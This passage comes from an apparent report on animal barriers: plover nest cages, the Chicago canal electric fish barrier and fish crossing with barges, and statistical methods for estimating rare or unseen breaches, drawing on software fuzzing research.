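The actual D is hard to measure because few Atlantic plovers carry identifying bands. In Cohen and colleagues' data, plovers abandoned 9.2% of caged nests and 4.5% of uncaged ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues assumed, using estimates from a panel of plover biologists, that 39% of abandonments mean the female has died. The extra 4.7 percentage points of abandonment would then mean that cages kill about 1.8% of females per nesting attempt. The benefit of cages easily outweighs that loss on an average beach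 but only just offsets it on the safe one.

The full model produced similar results. Cages raised population growth where nest losses were average or high, but it was unclear whether to use them where losses were low. Some of the biologists who took part were surprised that cages did so well. On the worst beaches, however, the population still shrank with cages, though more slowly than without them.

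The best decision about cages can differ between nearby beaches. Cohen and colleagues cite two adjacent sites in New York. Abandonment was 5.6% without cages and 8.6% with them at the first site, and 9.3% without cages and 29.8% with them at the second. On the same assumption about deaths, D would be about 1% at the first site and 8% at the second. Cages would be worthwhile at the second site only if predators were taking a large share of the uncaged eggs.

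PiperEx, an online tool for site biologists, makes this comparison by using a beach's own nest records to project population growth with and without exclosures. USGS's *plover inventory productivity library* offers the tool as guidance on whether to use them. PiperEx's developers recommend pooling five or six years of records because one year is often a poor guide to the next. When Stantial and colleagues applied the tool to New Jersey, it predicted that cages would not improve population growth there, despite the 62% rise in nest success.

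### Do predators learn to use the cages?

A sudden rise like the one in Alberta could mean that a few merlins had learned to look for plovers at cages. Cohen and colleagues mention sites where predators raided several caged nests within a very short time, as one experienced animal might. Some field staff also suspect that predators wait at cages for chicks to emerge. In the Great Plains experiment, however, chicks from caged nests survived better than the others, which is evidence against this being a general habit.

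In *The Implications of Predator Management for an Endangered Shorebird*, Beaulieu used observation, video and artificial nests in two Canadian national parks. Predators visited caged nests more often than uncaged ones and stayed longer. The cages attracted attention, but this doesn't show that predators had learned to seek them out, because a predator might investigate an odd object on a bare beach the first time it sees one. To show learning, a study would have to follow known individuals and find that they visit cages more as they gain experience.

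*Using GPS location data to assess red fox responses to predator exclosure* compared the movements of individual collared foxes on Fire Island, New York, before and after staff set up cages. Nine foxes were on average 641 m from the nests beforehand and 675 m afterwards, so they showed no general attraction to the caged nests. For five foxes tracked around hatching, the share of locations within 100 m of a nest rose from 4% to 15%, but with so few animals the rise could be chance. About half of the comparisons for individual foxes showed a change in movement, but the changes had no consistent direction.

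The two studies don't really conflict. Beaulieu measured visits by several kinds of predator, while the collar study measured whether foxes moved their activity towards nests over hundreds of metres. Neither provides much evidence about merlins, which did most of the damage in Alberta. It remains a reasonable guess that individual raptors learn the habit, but nobody seems to have tested whether they learn it from one another.

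Sulphur-crested cockatoos in Sydney learn from one another to open the lids of household bins for food. *Innovation and geographic spread of a complex foraging culture* (Klump, Martin and colleagues, 2021) used a survey of residents to show that the behaviour had spread from three suburbs before 2018 to 44 by late 2019. In the best model, which allowed for differences in the number of people reporting, social learning accounted for its arrival in 93.9% of those suburbs. The model also identified one place where a bird had probably invented the behaviour independently. A few skilled birds are enough to cause a problem in a suburb. At one site, only nine of 114 identifiable cockatoos succeeded, and another 27 tried and failed. *Is bin-opening in cockatoos leading to an innovation arms race with humans?* (Klump, Major and colleagues, 2022) found that residents also learn from one another how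 to protect their bins. Science News explains that the lid must still fall open when the bin is tipped for emptying, so many people start with something simple, such as a brick on top. One video shows a cockatoo nudging the brick off before opening the lid. According to Scientific American, residents who changed their method most often said they did so because the birds had defeated the old one.

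## The electric fish barrier near Chicago

The US Army Corps of Engineers runs an electric field across the Chicago Sanitary and Ship Canal at Romeoville, Illinois, to turn back fish, but the barrier has to let boats through. In ten days of trials in August 2016, researchers counted more than 2,000 crossings by small fish, all while barges were passing.

The canal is the only direct connection between the Mississippi River basin and the Great Lakes (Holliman, Killgore and Shea, *Development of Operational Protocols for Electric Barrier Systems*, 2015). Silver and bighead carp, two Asian species that eat plankton, escaped from ponds into the Mississippi system and spread up the Illinois River towards Chicago. If they became established in the lakes, they could eat much of the food that native fish depend on. Michigan Public's *Invasive carp get closer to Lake Michigan* (2026) values the region's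 fisheries at over $4 billion a year.

The Corps first planned the barrier to stop the round goby, an invader in Lake Michigan, from moving down the canal into the Mississippi basin. Congress authorised a study of the problem in 1990, but Sparks, Barkley and colleagues report in *Evaluation of an Electric Fish Dispersal Barrier* that it was too late to block the gobies by the time a demonstration barrier went live in April 2002. The barrier instead became the only one against carp moving up the canal. Its electrodes lie on the canal bed, where the field is strongest. This placement was probably better suited to stopping gobies, which live on the bottom, than the small fish that now gather near the surface downstream of the barrier.

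### How the current stops a fish

The electrodes send short pulses of direct current through the water. Engineers describe the strength of the field as the change in voltage over each centimetre of water (V/cm). A fish in the field has a higher voltage at one end of its body than at the other, and the difference is roughly

V = E × L × cos θ

where E is the field strength, L is the length of the fish and θ is the angle between its body and the current. A weak field makes the fish flee. A stronger one makes it lose its balance and stop swimming, so that the canal's flow can carry it back downstream. A fish pointing straight upstream gets the full voltage and one lying across the canal gets very little.

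The formula also shows why small fish need a stronger field. A 60 mm fish gets less than a third of the voltage that a 200 mm fish gets in the same water. The table applies the formula to four settings, for fish facing upstream. The duty cycle is the share of time the current is on.

| Barrier and date | Pulses | Duty cycle | Field at the surface | Voltage across a 200 mm fish | Voltage across a 60 mm fish |
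|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A, early 2009 | 5 a second, 4 ms each | 2% | 0.4 V/cm | 8 V | 2.4 V |
| 2A, later in 2009 | 15 a second, 6.5 ms each | 10% | 0.79 V/cm | 16 V | 4.7 V |
| 2B, August 2016 | 34 a second, 2.3 ms each | 8% | 1.04 V/cm (measured) | 21 V | 6.2 V |
| 2B, May 2026 | 34 a second, 2.3 ms each | 8% | 0.91 V/cm | 18 V | 5.5 V |

Barrier 2A opened in April 2009 and Barrier 2B in April 2011, both just downstream of the demonstration barrier. Each can produce a larger and stronger field than the demonstration barrier, covering about 44 m of canal. A fish swimming upstream meets a wide, weak field and then a narrow, strong one.

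With several barriers, the Corps can also repair one while another runs. According to the Monitoring and Response Work Group's *Monthly Activity Updates* (2026), one array of Barrier 1, at the upstream end, was off for 26 hours in May 2026 while staff fixed a leak. The group listed no other outage that month.

Barrier 2A's original setting was too weak. In April 2009 Holliman and his co-authors put 80 wild silver carp, 137 to 280 mm long, one at a time into a tank and raised the electric field in steps. At five pulses a second, the rate then used in the canal, the three settings they tried stunned only 25% to 63% of the fish, even though the field rose well above the canal's 0.4 V/cm. All three settings with 15 pulses a second stunned every fish, and the Corps adopted one of them that year. The original setting would have failed against known behaviour that exceeded its design limit, because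 the fish only had to keep swimming.

Tests of the new setting also left uncertainty, because they exposed only eight fish to each combination. A setting that failed to stun 31% of carp would still have a 5% chance of stunning all eight.

### The tagged carp of 2003

By then, a fish had crossed the demonstration barrier. Sparks and his colleagues put transmitters in 130 common carp, a related species that already lived in the canal, and released them 20 m below the barrier. They tracked the fish from April 2002 to December 2006. On 3 April 2003, one transmitter passed upstream through the field at the same time as a tow, a group of steel barges lashed together and pushed by a boat.

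A tracking boat found the transmitter above the barrier a week later. It never moved more than 100 m after that, so the fish was probably dead. Sparks and colleagues thought the tow might have dragged the fish along or distorted the electric field.

The company operating the barrier responded by increasing the duty cycle fivefold, and the team detected no more crossings. This is weak evidence that the change stopped them. Most of the transmitters stayed well downstream, and only four returned to within 400 m of the barrier after moving away, which means few fish may have encountered the new setting. If the tow dragged a stunned or dead carp through, stunning fish more reliably wouldn't have prevented that crossing.

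### Between the barges

Where a barge with a sloping bow meets one with a square end in a tow, the gap between them holds more than 50 cubic metres of water. Parker, a biologist at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, and a colleague tied or caged gizzard shad in front of barges and in these gaps. They found that barges could carry the fish past the electric barriers, although the caged fish could not have swum out of the gaps.

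In 2015 government scientists repeated the test with free-swimming golden shiners, a native fish similar in size and swimming ability to young carp. They released marked shiners in the gap or in front of a barge, and later cast nets into the gap to see which remained. USGS explains that a moving barge drags along the water in the gap and about three feet (0.9 m) of water around the hull, sometimes faster than a small fish can swim. *Entrainment, retention, and transport of freely swimming fish in junction gaps* (2016) reports that shiners less than 123 mm long travelled up to 15.5 km in the gaps, through locks and across the electric barriers, and showed no sign of harm.

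The steel hulls shielded the fish. The Corps had measured a field of only 0.06 V/cm in such a gap, which would put about 0.7 V across a 12 cm shiner. The open-water field of 0.91 V/cm would put 11 V across the same fish.

The scientists put the shiners in a gap or released them in the barge's path, so the trials show that a fish in a gap can cross, but not how often wild fish get into one.

### Beside the barges

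A tow going upstream can carry fish in the gaps between its barges. Davis, LeRoy and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects of tow transit* that a tow going downstream also helps fish move upstream, by a different mechanism.

In August 2016, researchers ran a hired towboat and six loaded barges, together 210 m long, back and forth across the barrier. They used two sonar units to monitor the strong field of Barrier 2B along the canal's western wall. Wild fish crossed the field upstream in 17 of the 19 downstream runs recorded. The number of fish crossing ranged from 0 to 822 per run, averaging 120, with a median of 49. The fish were between 38 and 92 mm long. None crossed before or after a tow passed.

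Sonar can't identify species, but all 310 fish the team caught nearby were shad. The count is a minimum number of crossings, because the sonar covered only a small part of the canal. The number of individual fish may be smaller, since schools also moved back downstream in 11 of the 15 recorded upstream runs, and the same fish could have crossed several times.

The tow changed the water in two ways. First, it weakened the field beside the hull by between 12% and 88%, with an average of 26%. Second, it created a return current. As a hull moves down a narrow canal, the water it displaces has to flow back past its sides. If the tow moves at speed *v*, its underwater cross-section is A and the canal's is C, the speed of the return current in still water is about

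u = v × A / (C − A)

The tow was 21.4 m wide and sat 2.7 m deep in the water, and the canal is about 48.8 m wide and 7.5 m deep. At 1.5 m/s, a typical speed in the trials, the formula gives 0.28 m/s. Davis and his co-authors measured an average of 0.29 m/s, after allowing for the canal's own flow. This current was usually strong enough to make the water beside the tow run upstream.

The return current seems to explain more of the variation between runs than the weakened field does. The number of fish that crossed was not significantly correlated with the drop in voltage. But the only two runs in which no fish crossed were also the only two in which the canal flowed fast enough to prevent a return current. If crossings and the return current were unrelated, the chance of this match would be one in 171.

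The weaker field probably also helped fish cross. An earlier study recorded fish 50 to 100 mm long crossing with no tow present when the barrier was nominally set to 0.91 V/cm. In 2016, no fish crossed the undisturbed field, which measured 1.04 V/cm, but each tow lowered it to 0.91 V/cm or less. Even a small drop in the field could therefore let fish of this size through.

Davis and colleagues saw the fish swim faster than drifting debris and change direction quickly, so the current alone did not carry them across. In one typical run, the water moved upstream at 0.24 m/s for 110 seconds, or about 26 m, little more than half the length of the electrified zone.

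### What the tank tests left out

In these crossings, fish pass through the barrier alongside boat traffic. The moving water can carry a fish in a gap between barges through the barrier, even if the fish is dead. The fish beside the hull were swimming upstream, as they did whenever they probed the barrier, but this time the current helped them. The boat created the weak point that let the fish through, whereas possums and stoats found weak points in electric fences on land.

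The tests used to choose the barrier's settings exposed one carp at a time to a uniform electric field in a tank of still water. This was a good way to choose a pulse rate, and in one respect it was stricter than the canal, because a fish in still water can turn sideways and reduce the voltage it receives. But the tests did not simulate boat traffic, such as 8,000 tonnes of loaded barges.

Most of what the tank left out was already documented. Engineers had published formulas for return currents by 1949. The tagged carp had crossed six years before Barrier 2A opened, and a 2005 report had warned that steel hulls might distort the field. Nobody had measured how currents and hulls together affected wild fish at the barrier, so the size of the problem was unknown. But the designers of 2A and 2B could have listed boats as a threat without predicting any new behaviour.

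Turning up the power is not a promising fix. Field strength is proportional to the voltage on the electrodes, so raising the field inside a gap from 0.06 to 0.91 V/cm would take about 15 times the voltage. Barrier 2A cannot sustain even twice its usual field. Closing the canal to barges would work, but it would defeat one of the barrier's purposes. In a statement published by DVIDS (2026), a US military news service, the Corps describes the barrier as a way to deter invasive species with "no disruptions" to navigation.

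### Have invasive carp crossed?

Silver and bighead carp have turned up above the barrier, but nobody knows how they got there. An agency statement in Riverbender in August 2022 listed three live captures: a bighead carp in 2010 and silver carp in 2017 and 2022. A survey crew also found a dead silver carp on a riverbank in May 2022.

The Invasive Carp Regional Coordinating Committee, a group of the agencies working on the problem, published analyses of the three silver carp. Its *Autopsy Complete of Silver Carp Captured 9 Miles from Lake Michigan* (2017) reports that the 2017 fish was a four-year-old male from the Illinois or middle Mississippi watershed and had lived above the barrier for no more than a few weeks to a few months. Its *Analysis Complete of Silver Carp Captured in Lake Calumet* (2023) reports that both 2022 fish came from the Illinois River watershed and had arrived fairly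 recently. It gives the route as unknown in all three cases.

Charlie Wooley, an official at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, told Michigan Public (2017) that the 2017 fish might have crossed the barrier or somebody might have moved it. The fish had no tag, and the barrier's video hadn't recorded it.

The barge studies don't do much to explain how these fish got past the barrier, because all three were recent arrivals and so were already adults when they did. At 0.91 V/cm, the live 2022 carp, which was 38 inches (97 cm) long, would get about 88 V from head to tail. Davis and his co-authors saw no fish much longer than 10 cm cross. A tow might still drag a large fish through, as one may have done in 2003, but it is at least as plausible that someone carried these fish past in a bucket or that they took a route around the barrier.

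The evidence shows that young carp could probably pass the barrier, but not that any have. After the shiner trials, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service cautioned that young carp might respond differently, and said it had no evidence of carp ever crossing in this way. *Field evaluation of the Automated Barge Clearing Deterrent (ABCD)* (Smith, LeRoy and colleagues, 2026) goes further, reporting that earlier research has shown tows can transport young invasive carp through locks and other barriers. This could happen at Romeoville only if young carp were close enough to get into the gaps.

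In August 2026 Illinois biologists found young invasive carp 80 miles (129 km) from Lake Michigan, about 43 miles (69 km) below the barrier. Alliance for the Great Lakes' *Invasive Carp Now Only 80 Miles from Entering the Great Lakes* (2026) calls this the farthest upriver that routine monitoring has found young carp. Davis and his co-authors had cited a 2015 record at about the same distance, so the young fish may not have advanced much in a decade.

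Adults are closer to the barrier. In May 2026 receivers twice detected a tagged silver carp just below Brandon Road lock, roughly 10 miles (16 km) downstream of the barrier, but not in the lock or above it. That month, crews fished the waterways above the barrier for two weeks, using 70 hours of electrofishing and 88,000 yards (80 km) of net. They neither caught nor saw any silver or bighead carp, according to the committee's *No silver or bighead carp found during intensive monitoring* (2026).

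The committee's *2025 Interim Summary Report* (2026) states that no known live tagged fish has ever crossed the barrier upstream. The word "live" excludes the carp of 2003. The tagged fish near the barrier are also common carp, and those the Corps tagged in 2025 averaged about 54 cm long. The 36 that it could track there that year are useful evidence about adults, but not about a 6 cm fish beside a barge. Even for adults, if 8% of such fish could cross in a year, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 36 would do so.

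### Bubbles and Brandon Road

Davis and his co-authors suggested preventing the return current from reversing the canal's flow, either by limiting the size, depth and speed of tows going downstream or by releasing more water. In one trial, a flow of 0.33 m/s, or about 133 cubic metres of water a second, was enough. In 2017 the agencies tested a water jet for flushing the gaps and ways of reducing the return current, as the committee describes in *2017 Preliminary Barge Study Results* (2018).

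A newer way to flush the gaps is a line of bubble diffusers. Smith and his co-authors tested this with a full-sized tow that approached a lock 119 times, with the bubbles on or off. Pilots reported no significant safety problems. The bubbles produced enough flow to expel all passive objects and many small young carp, but were less likely to remove larger young carp, which swim more strongly. These conclusions rest partly on a simple model of how the flow displaces fish, so they are not a direct count of carp removed.

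Bubbles and electricity seem to complement each other only in open water, where the small fish that are hardest to stun are also the easiest to flush out. A young carp 20 cm long that stays in a gap despite the bubbles will get only about 1.2 V when it reaches the electric barrier, so it could get past both. The shiner trials used smaller fish, so it is worth testing whether carp of that size stay in the gaps for long.

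The Corps plans to use the barge-clearing bubble system at Brandon Road, where every tow heading upstream has to enter a narrow approach channel. The U.S. Army's *First Construction Contract Awarded for Brandon Road Interbasin Project* also lists a bubble curtain and underwater sound, and Michigan Public mentions electricity. Carp would have to get past several deterrents, and the barge-clearing bubbles are meant to clear fish from around the barges. They won't stop the return current at Romeoville, but they could reduce the number of small carp that get that far.

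None of these deterrents appears to be operating yet. The whole project will cost about $1.15 billion. Fox (2026), in *USACE awards second contract for Brandon Road Interbasin Project*, reports that contractors finished preparing the site in July 2025 and that the Corps awarded a $113.8 million contract on 11 April 2026 for the rest of the first stage. The Corps stopped work on 24 July for an administrative review, the second in a year, and lifted the order on 2 September. In a letter published by Senator Durbin's office (2026), lawmakers say the delays have raised costs, although the final completion date has not changed. Byrne (2026), in *Construction Resumes On Illinois Carp Barrier Project*, reported in mid-September that building was under way again.

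## How often undocumented behaviour defeated a barrier

Undocumented behaviour clearly defeated one of the five barriers, the stovepipe guard on Guam. A looser definition raises the count to three. Nobody appears to have published such a count, so the counts, intervals and bounds below are original calculations. Five cases allow only a very rough estimate.

### The five barriers side by side

| Barrier | Main cause of failure | Failures | Out of | Undocumented route? |
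|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stovepipe guard, Guam | Undocumented behaviour | 5 snakes climbed the narrower test pipe | 15 snakes | Yes |
| Treesnake wall, Area 50 | Probably defects | 7 marked snakes caught inside | 78 released outside | No sign of one, but nobody saw them cross |
| Predator-proof fences, early sites | Defects and open ends | 9 sites with incursions | 18 sites | No sign of one |
| Cages round plover nests | Displaced loss | 68 nests where predators killed adults | 1,355 caged nests | Only on a wide count |
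| Electric fish barrier near Chicago | Passage with traffic | 17 boat runs during which fish crossed | 19 runs | Only on a wide count |

The rates in the table run from 5% to 89%, but they can't be used to rank the barriers because they count failures differently. A fence site counts as a failure if a single mouse got in. For the fish barrier, each failure is a boat run, and one of those runs had 822 crossings.

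A strict count includes only cases in which an animal got past the barrier through undocumented behaviour of its own, and only the lasso qualifies. The raptors never entered the plover cages, and the fish at Romeoville were either carried between barges or swimming upstream as usual.

The wide count includes any harm by a route that nobody had recorded when the barrier was designed. That adds the raptors at the plover cages and the fish that crossed with barges, bringing the count to three of five. However, the tagged carp had crossed alongside a tow years before Barrier 2A opened, so the fish barrier counts only if we date its design from the first version.

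The fences arguably belong on the list too. Stoats in Day and MacGibbon's pens got past live wires and smooth steel in ways that were probably new. But they did so only in trials, and the designers changed the fence before sanctuaries relied on it. The lasso also first appeared in a trial, but a wild snake later used it to reach a nest box.

An exact 95% interval gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with a count. For one barrier in five, it runs from about 0.5% to 72%, and for three in five, from 15% to 95%. These intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from these counts whether new behaviour is an occasional cause of failure or the usual one.

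Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat the five barriers as a random sample. The pole guard was included because a snake did something unexpected on it. All five barriers also failed in some way, so the count can't show how often new behaviour defeats barriers in general.

Pooling individual breaches doesn't help, because the result depends mostly on which barrier had a sonar unit. Popular Science reports that 15 snakes were seen using the lasso. Trappers caught seven marked snakes in Area 50 and 106 animals at Maungatautari, and sonar counted more than 2,000 fish crossings at Romeoville. If only the 15 snakes did anything new, undocumented behaviour caused less than 1% of these breaches, or about 12% if the fish are left out.

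### Beaten often, or ever beaten?

A manager might want to know how often attempts to cross a barrier succeed, or whether any new behaviour will ever defeat its design. These questions need different data. A trial can record hundreds of attempts in a few nights, but each design provides only one result for the second question, and a design that has not been defeated yet may be defeated later.

The pole guard would score quite well on the first question, because most snakes in the first trials failed to climb it, but it failed on the second within about four hours of video.

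Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds by a new method, and that a barrier faces 500 attempts a year. The chance of at least one such breach is about 5% in the first year and 63% within 20 years. A year without one is therefore weak evidence that the barrier will avoid one over its lifetime. The share of designs that have ever been beaten also rises with age, so a fair comparison would have to follow every design for the same number of attempts.

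### When nothing gets through

Many barrier trials end with no breaches, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. Simple arithmetic shows how high it could be.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

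If the true rate were any higher than this, a trial would have less than a 5% chance of ending without a breach.

For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this shortcut to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Keyhole surgery was spreading fast at the time, and some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died. The shortcut shows that after 100 operations without a death, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

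The same reasoning applies to hours of observation. If an event happens at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT), and the upper bound on λ is about 3/*T*. Three hours of video without a successful climb would therefore have been compatible with a rate as high as one climb an hour, or about ten in a ten-hour night.

*Surface material and snout-vent length predict vertical scaling ability in brown treesnakes* also reports no breaches of the rolled hood in tests where the snakes had a climbable surface below it. The upper bound on the breach rate depends heavily on whether we count attempts or animals.

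| Animals tested on the hood | Unit | Number without a breach | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown treesnakes | Attempts | 94 | 3.1% |
| Brown treesnakes | Snakes | 39 | 7.4% |
| Black rats | Attempts | 5,079 | 0.06% |
| Black rats | Rats | 21 | 13% |

The hood looks about 50 times better proven against rats than against snakes if you count attempts, but less well proven against rats if you count animals, because the team tested fewer rats than snakes.

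### Why animals are the safer unit

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. That is reasonable if success depends on luck, such as a grip that happens to hold, and in that case counting animals rather than attempts wastes information. But a new behaviour may be known to only a few individuals, and 240 failures by a rat that doesn't know it are no evidence of how a rat that does would perform.

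If 2% of the rats outside a fence know a way round the hood and always succeed, there is a 65% chance (0.98²¹) that a sample of 21 rats contains none of them. Letting the same 21 rats try another 5,000 times wouldn't change that. The bound of 0.06% per attempt, though correct for the rats in the pen, would be far too low for those in the forest.

The same trials offer some evidence of this. On the woven wire with the larger openings, 112 snakes made at least 1,031 attempts, and the only two successes were by the same small snake. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed and the snakes had tried about equally often, the chance of one snake making both breaches would have been less than 1%. So that snake was probably different, perhaps just thinner. The 95% upper bound on the barrier's failure rate is about 0.6% per attempt but 4.2% per snake.

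Most real cases probably fall between pure luck and pure skill. Survey statisticians deal with this by estimating ρ, the correlation between results from the same individual. If each animal makes *m* attempts, *n* attempts are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The rats averaged about 242 attempts each. With ρ = 0.1, their 5,079 attempts would be worth about 200, and the upper bound would be 1.5%. With ρ = 1, they would be worth 21. But a trial in which every attempt fails provides no way to estimate ρ, so the count of animals is the cautious choice.

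Even that count can overstate the evidence when the animals have a lot in common. None of the brown treesnakes in Bruce Jayne's laboratory would climb a pole by looping their bodies around it like a lasso, although some wild-caught snakes on Guam did. If all the animals in a trial come from one place or have lived in the same cages, adding more of them does little to rule out a behaviour found in animals elsewhere.

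An upper bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, and is usually well above the most likely rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be conservative may backfire in later predictions or decisions. It recommends stating what one really believes about the rate before the trial (a prior) and updating it with the trial data.

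The choice of prior matters when there are no failures. Two common priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates for the hood and the 39 snakes. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, gives an average estimate of 1/41, or 2.4%. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near zero and one, gives 0.5/40, or 1.3%. Both are far below the bound of 7.4%. A designer who knows how similar hoods have performed could justify a different prior, as long as they write it down before the trial.

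*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, an analysis of the 3/*n* rule, points out that pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. In the arena, for example, 160 snakes failed to climb either kind of woven-wire mesh, which gives a bound of 1.9%. Multiplying this by the hood's 7.4% bound gives 0.14%. For both true rates to be as bad as their bounds, two trials would each have had to produce a one-in-20 result, so the product is far more pessimistic than either bound alone. It could still be too low, because a snake that can climb the mesh may also be unusually good at getting round hoods.

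### Estimating the chance of a new route

Once a barrier has had some breaches, the record itself contains a clue about what is missing from it. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of routes seen exactly once:

chance that the next breach uses an unseen route ≈ routes seen once / all breaches

If a manager has recorded 20 breaches, and three of the routes appear only once, the estimate is 3/20, or 15%.

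The estimate works because a route recorded only once would have been new to someone who knew only about the other breaches. Of the 20 breaches on record, 17 share a route with at least one other and three do not. If the next breach resembles the past ones, it has about a 3 in 20 chance of using a new route.

According to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), the mathematician I. J. Good credited the method to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Ecologists now use it to estimate how many of the animals in a forest belong to species missing from their samples.

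Strictly, the calculation gives the chance that the 20th breach was new after 19 others. The chance for the 21st is slightly lower, because it follows 20 breaches rather than 19. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) tests an estimator designed to reduce this kind of bias. For barriers, random error is a much larger problem than this bias. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/*n*. For 20 breaches, that allows a typical error of up to 22 percentage points, so an estimate of 15% is very uncertain.

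A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, estimates the number of unseen routes. It divides the square of the number of routes seen once by twice the number seen twice, with a small correction for sample size. If the manager's record also has two routes seen twice, Chao1 suggests about two unseen routes. This estimate is usually low, because routes that are rare enough leave no trace in the record.

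Both methods depend on how finely the manager sorts the routes. The records of fences in New Zealand and Hawaii include nine cases of a reported or suspected route at a particular site. This count excludes the 18 early sites and Maungatautari, where the records don't match routes to individual sites or animals. Corroded skirts and open ends each appear twice. Five routes appear once: a jammed water gate, oversized mesh, tunnels under the skirt, gaps left by pigs and an old culvert. With the routes sorted this way, Good–Turing gives a 5/9, or 56%, chance that the next case involves a route not on the list.

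If corroded skirts, tunnels and pig gaps are grouped together as ways under the fence, only three routes appear once and the estimate falls to 33%. If the cases are sorted by the five causes of failure, no category has exactly one case, so the estimate falls to zero. None of these figures is wrong, and which one to use depends on the purpose. A manager deciding what to inspect needs the fine categories, while checking whether the five causes cover everything requires the broad ones.

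A new route also needn't involve new behaviour, as when a mongoose walks through a rusty hole. So the Good–Turing estimate gives, at best, an upper limit on the chance that the next breach will involve behaviour nobody has recorded.

### When the past is a poor guide

Good–Turing estimation relies on each route keeping the same chance of being used, but those chances change as animals learn. Patterson's foxes crossed his electric fence more often each season, and killings of plovers at Alberta's cages rose sharply within a year. An estimate from the early records would have been out of date by then.

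A population can also change without any individual learning. Rodda and colleagues note that the US government kept 2,000 to 3,000 snake traps on Guam and killed everything caught in them. If some snakes are born less inclined to enter traps, years of trapping could increase their share of the population. Rodda and colleagues thought it was too early for this to have happened around Area 50. The same change could occur with a barrier that kills or removes the animals it stops.

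Repairs can also raise the share of breaches that use new routes. Suppose the manager with 20 breaches a year blocks every known route. If the original estimate was right and the animals don't switch routes, about three breaches a year remain, all by routes nobody has seen before. The share of breaches by new routes rises from 15% to 100%, even though the barrier works much better. A high share may therefore be a sign of good maintenance, and any report that gives it should also give the total number of breaches.

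One event can also reveal several routes. A typhoon that opens four kinds of gap may add four routes to those seen only once. Counting them separately, when they all came from one storm, overstates how likely new routes are to appear in future.

### Lessons from software testing

Software testers have studied these problems with far more data than any reserve could collect. They use fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any cause a crash. When a fuzzer finds no crash, its user still doesn't know whether an untried input would cause one, just as a biologist who sees no animal cross a barrier during a trial doesn't know whether one could find a way past it later.

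Böhme proposed treating each input to a program as an animal caught by an ecologist, and the path it takes through the program as the animal's species. He ran a fuzzer for a week on a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared only once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. An input that caused a crash would have to take a new path, so this was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

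The estimate of how many paths remained was less accurate. After a day, the fuzzer had found roughly 5,100 paths, which was about 98% of all the paths it could reach by the Chao1 estimate of about 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, so the true share after a day was at most about 95%.

Böhme had also forecast how much of the program's code the fuzzer would run. After 10 minutes it had run 70.5% of the statements. He forecast 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. He attributes the jump to the way the fuzzer adapts, by keeping inputs that reached new code and trying variations on them. The animals in Day and MacGibbon's pens also changed their methods as they learned.

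The forecasts were good for most of the later periods, and Böhme's tests on six programs suggested that the fuzzer's adaptation did little harm to the estimates. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates are systematically and substantially too low for fuzzers that learn. An engineer who relied on them might have to run a test orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk.

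Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found an error in the opposite direction for fuzzers that don't learn. It arises because reaching one part of a program often opens up many others. In their invented example, the 100th input enters a new region and raises the number of program parts seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 then gives a "probability" of more than 10. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one such part. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%. A reserve could likewise count a typhoon once, however many gaps it opens in its fence.

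Lee and Böhme checked the estimates by running each fuzzer for 48 hours and comparing predictions from the first 24 with the later results. For fuzzers that didn't learn, their remedy cut the median error to about a fifth. For those that did, one existing estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and their own was too high by a factor of about 30 on average. Specialists with millions of observations were this far out once the fuzzer started to learn, so a manager with 20 breaches by a troop of macaques should not put much weight on a Good–Turing estimate.

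It isn't yet clear how much of the trouble comes from learning. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing fuzzers with and without feedback, and testing both on artificial programs whose reachable parts are all known. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) also proposes using artificial programs, and suggests changing the unit of sampling to see whether the estimate stays the same. Barrier researchers could copy both ideas cheaply. They could build a pen with a known number of hidden weak points, test how well the early escapes predict the rest, and calculate the result by attempt, by animal and by night.

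*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from ordinary software to machine-learning systems after release. It counts situations that appeared too rarely in the data as well as those that never appeared. Including rare cases seems sensible for barriers too, since a trial with two stoats is hardly better than a trial with none.

Each of these estimates covers only what the test could have found. Böhme points out that a fuzzer may be unable to generate some inputs, just as a net misses animals smaller than its mesh. A pen trial of snakes and rats, however long, gives no estimate of how a falling branch will affect the barrier.

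### Published surprises and unseen breaches

Barriers beaten by new behaviour are probably over-represented in any sample taken from the literature. A snake that climbs in a way nobody has seen before gets a paper in *Current Biology* and articles in National Geographic and Smithsonian magazine, while a stovepipe that keeps an ordinary rat snake out of a bluebird box for ten years goes unreported.

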